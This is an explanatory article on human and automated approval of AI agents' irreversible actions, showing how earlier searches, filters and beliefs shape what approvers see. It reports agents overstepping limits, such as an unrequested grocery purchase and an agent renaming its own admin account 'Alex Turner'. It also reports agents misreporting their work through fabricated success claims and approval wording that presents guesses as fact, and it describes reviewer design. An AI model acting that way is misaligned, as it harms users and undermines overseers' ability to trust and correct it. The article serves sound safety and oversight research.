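# How an AI agent's earlier reversible steps determine its irreversible actions, and what approvers need to see

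## Why agents ask for approval at the last step, and what that misses

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action, running it through a software tool and observing the result, until it judges the task done. An action might be a web search, a click or a shell command. Agents now shop, book, write code and manage mailboxes for people. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers make the agent stop for approval from a person or another program, usually just before such an action. By then the agent has interpreted the request, looked things up and dropped alternatives, and the approver may see none of that.

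A run's trajectory is the full sequence of steps the agent takes in one task, along with what it observes after each step. The approver is the person or automated system that allows or refuses an action. The approval request is what the approver sees when the agent stops and asks, and trajectory context is any information about earlier steps that comes with the request. Under final-only approval, the agent asks only at the irreversible step, and the approver sees only that step.

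*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), a rule for choosing the action aₜ at step t. The choice depends on the user's goal g, the constraints c, the latest observation oₜ and an internal state hₜ, which the agent updates as it works. Under final-only approval, the approver sees aₜ and normally knows g and c, having set them, but doesn't see hₜ, which contains what the agent has come to believe along the way.

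### Reversible at what cost?

A reversible step, such as a search, a note, a plan or a draft, is one whose direct effects someone can undo with little effort or expense. An irreversible step, such as a final-sale purchase, a sent message or a deletion without backup, has effects that nobody can undo, or only with great effort or expense. Many actions fall in between, and Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, defining it as how easily someone can correct or undo a failure. It lists payments, deletions and sent communications as irreversible, and classes work in a test environment as reversible, along with actions through outside services that can be undone under certain conditions. For example, a customer can cancel some hotel bookings for free until a deadline, but owes the full price afterwards.

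The effort of undoing an action also includes finding out that it went wrong. Before releasing Operator, a browser agent, OpenAI tested a version without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected use, such as purchases and email management. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could reverse eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two cases of labels wrongly removed from emails in bulk, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food delivery. Correcting the reminder takes seconds, but the user has to notice the error before missing the dose. To restore the labels, the user has to know which emails had them.

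### Where deployed agents stop

For Operator, OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. In its example of buying shoes, the agent searches, goes to the checkout page and completes the purchase, and the purchase is the step that needs a safeguard. The general rule was to ask before "finalizing actions that affect the state of the world". In one sample request, the agent has drafted an email asking for a password reset and asks whether to send it. In another, it has selected all the emails under a label and is about to delete them. Each request includes a screenshot of the current page but no account of earlier steps. *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, an unofficial and unverified copy of the agent's instructions, more explicitly tells the agent to confirm before the final step of any task with external side effects, but not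 before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. OpenAI kept the confirmation policy in a later version of Operator.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* records that the company has since folded Operator into ChatGPT agent and then replaced that with ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the current system still asks before actions that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. Otherwise it can keep working after the user has closed the computer. By default it also asks before opening a new website. This separate, earlier check controls which sites the agent may visit, but not what it concludes from them.

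OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* gives a similar list for an agent working in the app's browser. The agent needs confirmation to make purchases, delete data, send messages, change account permissions or share personal information, while its ordinary uses include comparing options and updating a shopping cart. Before sharing sensitive information, it must also explain what it will send, where and why. OpenAI (2026) applies the same pattern to a plugin for Apple Messages, which can read and search a user's conversations but by default asks for approval of the text and recipients before it sends anything.

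*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling a page is labeled never irreversible, so it runs at once. Uploading a file is labeled always irreversible, so the user is asked to approve or disapprove it. Clicking a button is labeled maybe irreversible, because a click can open a menu or place an order, and a separate language model decides whether that particular click needs a human. Approval isn't limited to the last step, since the user also edits and accepts a plan before the agent starts, and can watch the run and interrupt it. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* adds that users can require approval for every action. It also counts closing a browser tab as irreversible, though few people would, so the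 classification is partly the designer's choice.

Coding agents ask for approval more often, but whether they ask still depends on what the action would do. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, its programming agent, Claude Code, in Manual mode searches and reads files in the working directory without permission, but needs permission for shell commands and file edits. Anthropic exempts shell commands that only read, such as those that list a directory or print a file. The example prompt in its permissions guide shows the command `npm test`, the description "Run the test suite" and a question whether to proceed. Many of the actions that trigger a prompt are easy to undo, so Claude Code also asks for approval before the final step. But it doesn't ask about the reading from which it forms its beliefs. On several plans, sessions now start in a mode where an automated reviewer decides most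 of these prompts in the user's place. Even in that case, Anthropic says, no user-written rule can pre-approve the removal of certain critical paths.

Developers can also prohibit some actions outright. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars the company's browser agent from making purchases and permanent deletions, even if the user allows them, and Operator refused banking transactions. An approval step that relies on the agent to ask can fail. The AI Incident Database's *Operator* page lists a February 2025 case in which a user asked for a price comparison and the agent reportedly bought $31.43 worth of groceries without asking.

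### The case for asking only at the end

The steps before the last one do no direct harm. If an agent searches for the wrong shoes or puts the wrong pair in the cart, it wastes a little computing time, and it may well catch the mistake itself two steps later. Approving every search would be more trouble for the user than the errors it prevented.

That person also has other things to do. Agents take from a few minutes to a few hours on a task, and people delegate tasks to be rid of them. Mozannar and colleagues made it a guiding principle to interrupt the user as little as possible, and Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm users or miss critical failures. People who face one request after another tend to start approving without reading, so after ten questions about searches, they may not give the eleventh, about the payment, the care it needs. A single request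 per task is more likely to get a considered answer.

The strongest reason to ask for approval at the last step is that a misread page or a malicious instruction on a website cannot cause an irreversible loss until the agent takes an irreversible action. A check just before that action can therefore catch errors from any source, including sources nobody foresaw. An earlier check would miss any errors the agent makes afterward. The approver at the end also has a specific action to judge, with a price, a date and a recipient, whereas an approver halfway through would be judging a plan that the agent might drop.

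OpenAI makes this argument for Operator, saying that even if the model has made a mistake, the user can intervene before it takes effect. The company credits confirmations with cutting the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. In its tests on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, on average. That figure measures only whether the agent asks. For confirmations to cut the risk by 90%, users must also recognise and refuse nearly every wrong action they are shown.

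### Right on its face, wrong in its history

A proposed action can meet every stated requirement and still be wrong because of how the agent arrived at it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an agent that makes an unverified assumption at step two and builds later steps on it, until it is relying on a series of inferences it has not checked against the facts. The agent typically leaves no record of what it did not know or what it assumed. Chen and colleagues likewise separate the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where the condition behind it arose. They mainly discuss stages in a system's life, such as training and deployment, but the distinction applies equally well within a single run.

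Take an invented case. An agent must buy water-filter cartridges for two office dispensers, for under $400, to arrive by Friday. The run goes as follows:

1. The agent opens last year's order and takes the cartridge model from it: F-200.
2. It reads a note from the facilities team saying that the new dispensers take F-210, and ignores it.
3. It filters the shop's catalogue by F-200.
4. It shortlists three lots, all of them F-200.
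5. It chooses one and asks: "Buy 12 F-200 cartridges, $348, arrives Thursday, final sale."

Until it asks for approval, the agent can redo any of its steps in seconds. Changing the filter from F-200 to F-210, for example, takes one click. The approver checks the proposal against the task and sees that the order is for cartridges, costs $52 less than the limit, will arrive a day early, and is clearly marked as final sale. The approver finds nothing to object to and says yes. On Thursday the office receives twelve cartridges that don't fit its dispensers and that it can't return.

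The same approver would have refused if the agent had proposed to spend $438 or to accept delivery on Monday, because the approver could find those errors by comparing the request with the task and with what they already knew. The request with the wrong model number is consistent with the task, so the error is visible only in the agent's earlier steps, in the note it read at step 2.

Whether an approver can spot an error in the request depends on what they already know. A member of the facilities team who had installed the dispensers would see "F-200" and refuse at once. The same applies to Operator's mistakes. A user who knows the right address can spot a wrong one, but they can spot a wrong date on a medication reminder only if they remember the prescription. People often hand a task to an agent so they don't have to remember such details.

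None of this is an argument against stopping before the purchase. Final-only approval combines two decisions, when the agent should stop and what the approver should see, and most arguments for it concern only when to stop. The early steps are harmless and the last step is the last chance to intervene, which justifies stopping at step 5 but not leaving step 2 out of the request. Approvers have limited attention, so the request should be short, but it can still fit one more line, and "facilities note says F-210" would have been enough here. Choosing that line is hard because a real trajectory may run to dozens of steps, most of them irrelevant to the decision, and an agent that passed over the note while shopping is likely to pass over it again when it writes the request.

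## How earlier steps settle the final action

When an agent reaches an irreversible step, it usually picks one option from a small set and asks to go ahead. Its earlier steps have already determined what is in that set and how the agent rates it. A simple formula keeps these two effects apart:

a = arg max û(c; h), over all c in C(h)

Here h is the history of the run so far. C(h) is the candidate set, the options still under consideration when the agent makes its final choice. The function û(c; h) is the agent's estimate of how well option c would serve the user, and a is the option with the highest estimate. A language model doesn't normally write down these estimates, but the formula describes its choice well enough to show where that choice can go wrong.

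### Three ways to pick the wrong option

Let u(c) be the real value of option c to the user, and c* the best option available anywhere. If the agent picks something worse than c*, then either C(h) doesn't include c*, or it does and the agent rated another option at least as highly. A wrong rating can come from a false belief about an option or from a misread goal. An agent that misreads the goal may know every fact about the options and still rank them by the wrong standard.

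Each of these errors can lead to the wrong water filters:

- The agent filters the catalogue by F-200, as in the run described earlier, so no F-210 cartridge reaches the shortlist.
- The agent applies no filter and sees the F-210s, but believes from last year's order that the dispensers take F-200, and rejects the F-210s as incompatible.
- The agent knows that the new dispensers take F-210, but understands the task as "repeat last year's order". For that goal F-200 is the right choice.

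The approver gets the same request every time, 12 F-200 cartridges for $348, but the remedies differ, and one may not be enough. In the original run, removing the filter would have put F-210 back on the list, but the false belief that led the agent to set the filter would still have counted against F-210.

The formula also shows how much of a loss comes from the shortlist. If b is the best option in the candidate set, then

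u(c*) − u(a) = [u(c*) − u(b)] + [u(b) − u(a)]

The first bracket is what the user loses because better options never reached the shortlist, and the second is what the user loses because the agent chose poorly from it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) calculates u as the value of meeting the user's need minus the price, counting that value only if the purchase meets every requirement. Suppose working cartridges are worth $600 to the office and twelve F-210s cost $372. The best purchase is then worth $228. The F-200s don't meet every requirement, so buying them for $348 is worth −$348, which is $576 less. If the agent chose the cheapest of its three F-200 lots, the second bracket is zero and the whole loss comes from the first. An approver who compared all three lots would conclude that the agent had chosen well.

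### What each stage passes on

The path from the user's words to the approval request has seven stages. Agents often repeat or combine them, and may skip some in a short task.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What disappears | Trace in the final action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the task | The user's words | A goal and constraints | Other readings of the words | A target that fits one reading |
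| Choosing where to search | The goal | A site, file or tool, and a query | Everything outside that source | At most the name of the source |
| Filtering | Search results | A shortlist | Items that fail the filter or that the agent never opens | Only the winner |
| Recording beliefs | Pages and files | Notes and assumed facts | Doubts, conflicting evidence, often the source | A value, such as a model number |
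| Planning and filling in parameters | Goal, shortlist, notes | An action with exact arguments | Other plans and targets | The arguments |
| Summarising a long run | The full history | A shorter text to work from | Details and rejected options | Usually none |
| Wording the request | The action and the remaining history | A message to the approver | Whatever the agent leaves out | The wording itself |

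### "Cancel my job"

A short instruction leaves the agent to work out what it refers to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. Anthropic designed auto mode, its automated reviewer, to block such a deletion because the user may have meant a different job and the chosen one could belong to someone else.

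In this case C(h) was the list of jobs from the cluster, and û was similarity of names. This was the wrong standard for ranking the jobs, because the user cared about which job was theirs, and a colleague's job can have the more similar name. The agent also made the decisive choice after the query and before the deletion, so a log of its actions would contain both tool calls but not the reason for picking that job. The only trace of the choice in the final action is the job's identifier. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named "job abc123", its reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that identifier in a query or made it up.

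In another case from the same log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If so, the agent would have deleted the wrong kind of branch however carefully it matched the names, because it had listed only remote branches.

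### Where the agent looks

An agent can find only what its chosen source contains, and it often chooses between sources based on a short description. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how the order and wording of these descriptions affect which tool an agent picks. Given two neutral descriptions, OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude picked it in 21%. In a list of five tools, DeepSeek, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked the one with the sales-heavy description in every trial, regardless of its position. Claude picked it in 47% of trials, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Both results are exploratory, and order mattered most when the descriptions gave the agent no other basis for choosing.

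Bansal and colleagues compared how well agents did when they were given good candidates and when they had to find candidates themselves. In their simulated market, customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The customer's agent either started with the three businesses that best matched the request or wrote its own queries and went through the results ten at a time. When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome for customers. They did less well when they had to search, so assembling the candidate set accounted for much of the shortfall.

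In a market of 100 customers and 300 restaurants, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut the total value to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses listed, so they chose from far fewer businesses than the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses wasn't associated with better purchases.

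All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that this helps explain the harm from longer lists, because an agent that writes to more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first. They add that the effect may come partly from the design of their market. A person approving the payment would see the accepted offer but not a better one that arrived later.

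### The order of options on a page

An option's position can affect an agent's choice even when the agent can see every option. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. One page held all the information the agent needed, so position could not affect the choice by keeping the best product out of the candidate set. For each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 random arrangements, varying position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges such as "Sponsored". The agent received a screenshot and an instruction to choose a good product for a typical person.

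In tests, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all tended to choose products in the top row, but they differed on the columns. With eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the one at the bottom right an estimated 4.5% of the time, and one in the second or third column of the top row about five times as often. GPT-4.1 tended to choose the first column, and its estimated coefficients imply that it would pick the top-left product about 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% if position had no effect. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by about 17%.

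Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect, which persisted when they received a plain-text list instead of a screenshot. An "Overall Pick" badge also raised the chance of selection from 10% to 24.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A request to buy the chosen lamp would not include its row or its badge.

The user in these experiments had stated no preference, so position could easily affect the choice. When Allouah and colleagues specified a budget, colour or brand that only one product matched, the same three models almost always chose it. They were less reliable when they had to notice a small advantage unprompted. GPT-4.1, for example, missed the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was slight.

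### Do later models still do this?

The three models in that experiment date from 2025, and an update can change which row a model favors. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row, while the official release favored the top.

Later studies still find that order affects choices, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopper picked the product presented first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the products differed little in other ways. That study includes older models such as GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence about the newest ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) randomised the order of titles in a song-choice experiment and found little position bias in most language models and more in people.

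*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) distinguishes the listings an agent inspects from the one it chooses. Across 7,000 sessions with five language models, the agents searched more widely than human shoppers, but were still less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, and least likely to inspect those in the middle. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at lower reasoning effort. Higher effort also reduced the penalty on middle listings in every model that had one. How much position affects a model may therefore depend on how its developer or user has configured it.

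The order in which an agent sees evidence can also affect what it believes. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on questions with a right and a wrong answer. For each question, the first page of search results always contained the same documents, some supporting the right answer, some the wrong one and some neither. Only the order of the documents supporting either answer changed. This order detectably affected nine models' answers, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Too many responses from the tenth, Fable, were missing to establish even the direction of the effect.

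The study detected no such effect in nine of the ten models when they received all the evidence in full at the start. The two conditions differ in more than order, so the comparison is only suggestive. But an agent that searches for itself can stop after the first persuasive document. Some of the errors were concentrated in runs where the agent never opened the document with the right answer, while others persisted because the agent opened it but misjudged the evidence.

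### How a belief becomes an argument

An agent often stores what it has learned in a plan or a list of facts, and later steps use that text without checking the source. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace failed runs back to their first error. That error often came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, usually because the plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption. They also note that a stored item can be intact and still be wrong. For example, the text "F-200" is the same whether the agent read it on the dispenser or on last year's order.

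The agent then uses such values as the action's arguments. If it lacks a value, it may invent one. In some of the failed runs, agents passed a tool a placeholder, such as a dummy key for a map service or the file path "path_to_local_copy", and the tool reported success. When a later step relies on that success, the agent has no obvious reason to question the value.

An agent's planning can also lock it into a course of action. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding et al., 2026) represents an agent's state as its past actions plus the current page, because the page alone doesn't record which searches or menus led there. On a set of web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through in nearly half of its runs, and web agents more generally kept repeating unproductive actions or committed to a poor route. Adding explicit intermediate goals during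 the run raised the success rate of models such as Gemini by about 10 percentage points. Since the underlying model stayed the same, this suggests that the route was part of the problem.

### The "Alex Turner" run

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, that shows how a few steps can commit an agent to a false belief. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question to a different colleague, addressing the message to Alex, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still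 renamed.

Wang, Wen and colleagues trace the error to the agent's decision to rename an account rather than search the staff directory. The agent could have undone the renaming in seconds, but it could not take back the message once the colleague had read it. If only the final action had needed approval, the approver would probably have seen only the message's text and recipient. A careful reader might have noticed that the recipient wasn't Alex, but nothing in the request would have shown that the agent had just renamed an account "Alex Turner".

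After sending the message, the agent believed that Alex had the question, and that belief narrowed its options further. It could have searched the directory or asked someone else for help with almost no effort, but neither made sense while it expected a reply. Two observations in the run contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent acted on neither. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent.

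### Summaries and the wording of the request

A long run can contain more text than a model can process at once, so some agents replace the older part with a summary. Anything missing from the summary can no longer affect û unless the agent looks it up again. In the cartridge run, a summary might read "Dispensers take F-200; three lots shortlisted". This accurately records what the agent believes, but it omits the facilities note and the fact that the model number came from an old order. The agent would think to check the model number only if it doubted something recorded as fact.

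Handing work to another agent has a similar effect. Anthropic notes that when one agent delegates to another, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so whatever the first agent decided looks like something the user authorised. In several of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, a managing agent gave its group a garbled or different task. The agents that produced the answer never saw the real question, so even a flawless answer would have served the wrong goal.

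The agent also bases its approval request on what it concluded in earlier steps. If it believes it has found the user's job, it may write "Cancel your job abc123?", where "your" presents a guess as fact. The approver most needs to check whether the job is theirs, but the wording implies that it is. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's reviewer ignores the agent's own explanations, since an agent might talk it into a bad decision by claiming that a target is "definitely agent-owned".

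### When early choices do not bind

An agent can keep an early choice from settling the final action by revisiting that choice before taking the action. It can search again to find a missing option, run a check to correct a false belief, or ask the user a question that reveals a misread goal. In the cartridge run, rereading the facilities note would have been enough. In the "cancel my job" case, the agent could have listed only the user's jobs and, if there were several, asked which one to cancel.

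Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose three kinds of pause, depending on what the agent lacks. If the tool needs information the user hasn't given, the agent should ask for only that information. For example, an agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" should ask which Sarah, how much and why. If the agent can't confirm a fact the action depends on, it should run one limited check, then either continue or hand the task over. If it has the facts but no clear permission for a binding step, it should state the consequences and ask for approval. Only this last pause resembles an ordinary approval request, and it assumes the agent has already resolved the other two problems.

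They argue that current tests discourage such pauses. In the database tasks of AgentBench, a benchmark for agents, the score depends on the final state of the table, so an agent that correctly guesses a record's ID scores the same as one that checked it. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, an agent that spends extra steps on verification risks running out of steps and scoring nothing. Developers who choose agents by these scores have little reason to prefer agents that check their work.

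Rechecking helps only if the agent reconsiders the mistaken assumption. In the failed runs studied by Wang, Wen and colleagues, agents that noticed they were going in circles typically made a new plan for the next action but kept the belief that caused the loop, so it returned in a different form. A shopping agent that searches three more shops for F-200 cartridges has likewise done more work without reconsidering its assumptions. Restoring an earlier saved state doesn't help either if the saved plan already contains the error.

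Some early choices also settle the final action without doing any harm. If two office lamps are equally good and cost the same, it hardly matters that the agent bought the one in the top row. But the cartridge model was worth checking again because the whole order depended on it.

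## Where errors enter an agent's run

In the invented cartridge order, the agent made its mistake at step 1, but nothing looked wrong until delivery. Researchers who have read real failed runs from start to finish often find the same pattern, though less often in customer-service work than in web research. A result from a widely used benchmark seems to contradict this, because success there depends heavily on the few steps that change something and hardly at all on the number of searches and lookups in between. If that meant the earlier steps didn't matter, an approver could safely ignore them.

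### Origin, symptom and evidence

Wang and colleagues, who described the "Alex Turner" run, filled in the same form for 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task. Three of its fields matter most for approval:

- The origin is the earliest step at which the run went wrong in a way that reached the result.
- The symptom is the step at which the agents give the failing output as final, or at which the run ends.
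- The evidence field records whether anything before the symptom contradicted the mistaken belief, and whether an agent acted on it, acknowledged it and carried on, never mentioned it or never saw it.

In the cartridge run, the error originated at step 1, when the agent copied the model number from last year's order. The facilities note at step 2 contradicted that number, and the symptom was the request to buy at step 5.

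Of the 95 runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed runs on question-answering tasks. In these, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from origin to symptom was 67% of the run. Many of the runs were short, so that distance was typically five or six steps, but the longest distance was 126 steps.

Human annotators had already marked a decisive step in each Who&When run, the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The origin Wang and colleagues identified was the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 (by a median of three steps), and a later one in the remaining 11. In most of those 11, the annotators had picked a real error that the agents went on to repair, while a different error caused the failure.

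In 42% of runs, the error began when an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made an unsupported claim, such as reporting a lookup or check it never performed. Misread or dropped observations accounted for 11%. Most of the rest came from garbled handoffs between agents or faults in tools, and only four runs began with a defective task description. Unsupported claims usually affected the result within about five steps, while misread observations took a median of 8.5.

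In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In nearly half of those 68, the evidence appeared before the agent made the error. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 runs and acknowledged it but carried on in 19, which together make up 88% of the runs with evidence. In one of these, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs, and no response fully removed the error.

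These figures have serious limitations. Claude, a language model, did the annotation, with one instance reading each run. Wang and colleagues checked by hand the 11 runs in which Claude placed the error's origin after the human-labelled step, but report no wider human check. Claude placed the origin within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs, but in only 45% of the long ones. More than half of those long runs ended when the model provider's content filter cut them off and the surrounding software printed an answer that no agent had written. Because the agents did not finish those runs, it is less certain that the early error would have made the run fail.

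The tasks were question answering and programming in closed test environments, and at most three of the 95 runs changed anything in a shared or outside system. Mistakes typically showed up as a wrong answer, which someone can still discard. The study therefore measures how mistakes persist to the end of a run, but not how often they lead to a wrong purchase or deletion.

### Early errors and late signs in coding runs

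In a larger study, *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs in which coding agents worked through a command line. Of these, 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. The runs covered 89 tasks and seven models, most of them from 2025. Claude drafted the annotations, and two people then read each failed run and decided the final labels.

In one study, the failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The error that determined the failure came at a median of step 7. The median was about step 12 for lock-in, the study's term for the step after which the agent never got back on track, and about step 16 for the first visible sign of trouble.

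In one of these runs, an agent had to build a website and save it in a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, where it wrote every page of the site. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to add its work to the repository and learned that it wasn't in one.

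A run can be locked in and still be reversible. Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable only in the sense that they saw no recovery. The website files were still in a folder, and a person who noticed the mistake at step 10 could presumably have moved them with one command, but the agent's belief about where it was had become fixed. An approver who doesn't share that belief may still be able to rescue the run long after the agent has stopped looking for the mistake.

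The agent itself usually had little time to correct the error. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, and 39% of failed runs had no gap, but 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it. Most often in these runs, accounting for 30.7% of all failures, the agent acted on an assumption it hadn't checked. One agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which means a program for running commands as administrator isn't installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the requested folder and created it somewhere else. In another third of the failures, the agent lacked the knowledge or skill for the task, and its earlier steps may contain nothing to alert an approver.

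These results, which come from different tasks and use labels based on human judgment, broadly agree with those of Wang and colleagues. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success on the basis of fabricated evidence, and 84% of those fabrications began at or after lock-in. An agent's reports late in a run can therefore make a failing run look successful.

### How early depends on the task

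Deep-research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write up what they find, show a more mixed pattern. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 100 questions chosen because they tend to produce errors. They separated source errors from later errors that appeared to follow from them. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of source errors fell in the first third of the run. Salesforce's open-source agent had fewer early source errors and made over 40% of its errors in the last third.

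The links are only possible dependencies, since Zhan and colleagues inferred them from the text and did not rerun the agents with the first error removed. In the five systems whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions were based on an earlier unsupported claim. More generally, the agents tended to rely on what they found first and used much less of what they retrieved late in a run, even when it was more relevant to the question.

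In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that many errors occurred in the middle of the run or later. They collected 486 failed runs, 400 from τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and 86 from a benchmark of long programming tasks. Three people annotated each run, with suggestions from language models. The annotators looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the run succeed. That mistake is close to the decisive step in Who&When and can fall later than the origin as Wang and colleagues define it.

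Some of the difference in timing is thus a matter of definition. Qi and colleagues attribute the late errors to the order of work in these tasks. A customer-service agent first asks what the customer wants and looks up their records, and a programming agent first explores the codebase, so neither has much to decide until then. The customer-service runs are the closest in these studies to the purchases and cancellations for which people want approval, so a median of 18% is a poor guide to where the mistake behind a wrong refund will be.

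### What failed runs leave out

Studying only failed runs overstates how often errors are fatal and warnings are ignored, because the runs in which an agent caught its mistake mostly succeeded and were left out of the sample. Wang and colleagues' 88% is the share of failed runs with contradicting evidence in which the agent had that evidence and didn't act on it, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that an agent will ignore contradicting evidence whenever it encounters some.

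Even failed runs contain many repaired errors. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors, about 7.6 per run. Excluding the one critical error in each run, the agent later repaired 62% of the remaining 331, and 31% persisted to the end. The other 7% stayed uncorrected but did no harm, as when an agent miscounted four search results as two and never used the number. Annotators often disagreed about which outcome applied, so the exact split is uncertain.

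Zhao and colleagues found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Including the failed runs, about 1,600 runs contained an error, and a little over a quarter of those still succeeded. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, at 74% and 72%. When a signal appeared, agents responded to at least one before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones.

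If the last two percentages refer to runs that had a signal, agents responded in about 56% of all such runs, successful and failed together. The figure for failed runs alone is 37%, so a sample of failures would understate how often agents respond. The comparison doesn't prove that responding to signals causes success, since an easy task may make both a warning easier to understand and success more likely.

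An early mistake in a run is a weak reason to refuse the action at the end. The approver needs to know whether the agent corrected the mistake and whether the proposed action still depends on it.

### The case for guarding the steps that change something

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for concentrating on the consequential step. It divides agents' actions into those that change the outside environment, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, and those that only gather information. State-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of steps. Not all of them are irreversible, but they include nearly all the irreversible actions that need approval.

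The runs came from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop by reading and changing a database. For each run, Cuadron and colleagues counted the state-changing calls, M, and the other calls, N, and compared both counts with those in a successful reference run for the same task:

d₁ = |M(run) − M(reference)|

d₂ = |N(run) − N(reference)|

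They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of success change with each additional unit of d₁ or d₂ while the other stays fixed. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds don't change, and 0.5 means each extra mismatch halves them.

| Model | Tasks | Odds ratio per mismatch in state-changing calls | Odds ratio per mismatch in other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
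| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

If a GPT-5 run on an airline task has an even chance of success, one state-changing call too many or too few lowers that chance to about 12%, while one extra or missing lookup lowers it to 49%. The effect of state-changing calls was statistically significant in all six rows, and the effect of other calls was significant in three.

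Cuadron and colleagues also tested a safeguard. Before each state-changing action, a second model describes the proposed change in plain language, including its preconditions and intended effects, and asks the user to confirm it. The safeguard also repeats the relevant rules to the agent just before the action and clears old material from the agent's working text. Confirmation requests interrupt the conversation about once every six turns.

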